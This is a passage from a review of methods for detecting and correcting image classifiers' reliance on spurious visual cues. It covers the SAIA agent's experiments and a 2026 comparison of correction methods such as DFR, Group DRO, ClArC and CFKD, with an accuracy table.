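*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) presents SAIA, an agent that automates more of the search. SAIA uses a language model that can run the classifier and generate or edit images. Given a category such as "teacher", it proposes features that might affect the classifier's score, makes images to test them, and revises its proposals based on the results.

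SAIA tests each conclusion it reaches, for example that the classifier favours teachers in classrooms, on new images. Half show a teacher in a classroom and half show a teacher elsewhere. If the classifier's scores for the two halves are too similar, SAIA starts another round of experiments. It can run up to ten rounds, but usually stops after two to four.

The team tested SAIA on 130 models with known faults. Each model combined an object detector with a second model that checked for a feature, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowered the score if the feature was missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than three simpler systems' did, and the predictions generally improved from round to round. For models that relied strongly on the feature, SAIA's descriptions also had a consistent but modest advantage in matching the true fault. A language model that compared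 the descriptions with the fault preferred SAIA's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

SAIA also found new examples of context reliance in widely used models. CLIP, which matches images with text, gave higher scores to teachers in classrooms and to scientists in traditional laboratories. A version of the object detector YOLOv8 trained for driving relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A car that detects pedestrians less reliably away from crosswalks could be dangerous, but SAIA only reports the dependence, and people must decide whether it is a fault.

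The search is weaker when a model uses more than one cue. The team built five models that needed two features together and five for which either feature was enough. SAIA identified both features in 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second, probably because it stopped after finding one. The Fisher vector horse classifier used tags in some photographs and hurdles in others, so a search that stopped at the hurdles would have missed the tags.

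SAIA can also test only features that its language model proposes and its image generator can draw. It did worse on models with unusual faults, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to men, and the team suggests that the language model's learned associations may have limited the search. A faint scanner trace would be even harder to describe in a prompt. The comparison images can also differ in ways other than the feature being tested. For example, a picture of a teacher outside a classroom may also lack a blackboard, desks and pupils. Editing one feature of an existing picture gives stronger evidence. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so newer language models may well find more.

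### Removing a cue after finding it

Delzer and Bender's April 2026 study compared five ways to correct a classifier: DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD. DFR retrains only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Group DRO gives more weight in training to the groups on which the classifier does worst. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue and removes it, while RR-ClArC trains the network to respond less to that direction.

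The table gives average accuracy over the four groups for six of the nine datasets. All methods except CFKD received correct labels for the cue. In the second tissue dataset, one of the four groups was rare, instead of two.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Smiles | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
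| Blond hair | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Tissue, two rare groups | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Tissue, one rare group | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine datasets. Only Group DRO and P-ClArC improved the average on all nine, though sometimes by less than one point. On the second tissue dataset, CFKD left the average unchanged and lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

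The study is not an independent check of CFKD, because Delzer and Bender both co-wrote the 2025 paper on it, and the CFKD results are identical in the settings the two papers share. A teacher network trained on balanced data also helped CFKD. DFR was probably at a disadvantage, because outside the follicle dataset it had only 32 images for retraining.

Correction becomes less reliable when the labels for the cue come from SpRAy. On the follicles, DFR's average fell from 82.7% to 76.1%, and RR-ClArC's 68.8% was worse than no correction. RR-ClArC did better with SpRAy's labels on one version of the squares, a result Delzer and Bender attribute to unreliable model selection. In most of the datasets, each rare group had only two validation images, so a single image could change which version of the corrected network they kept.
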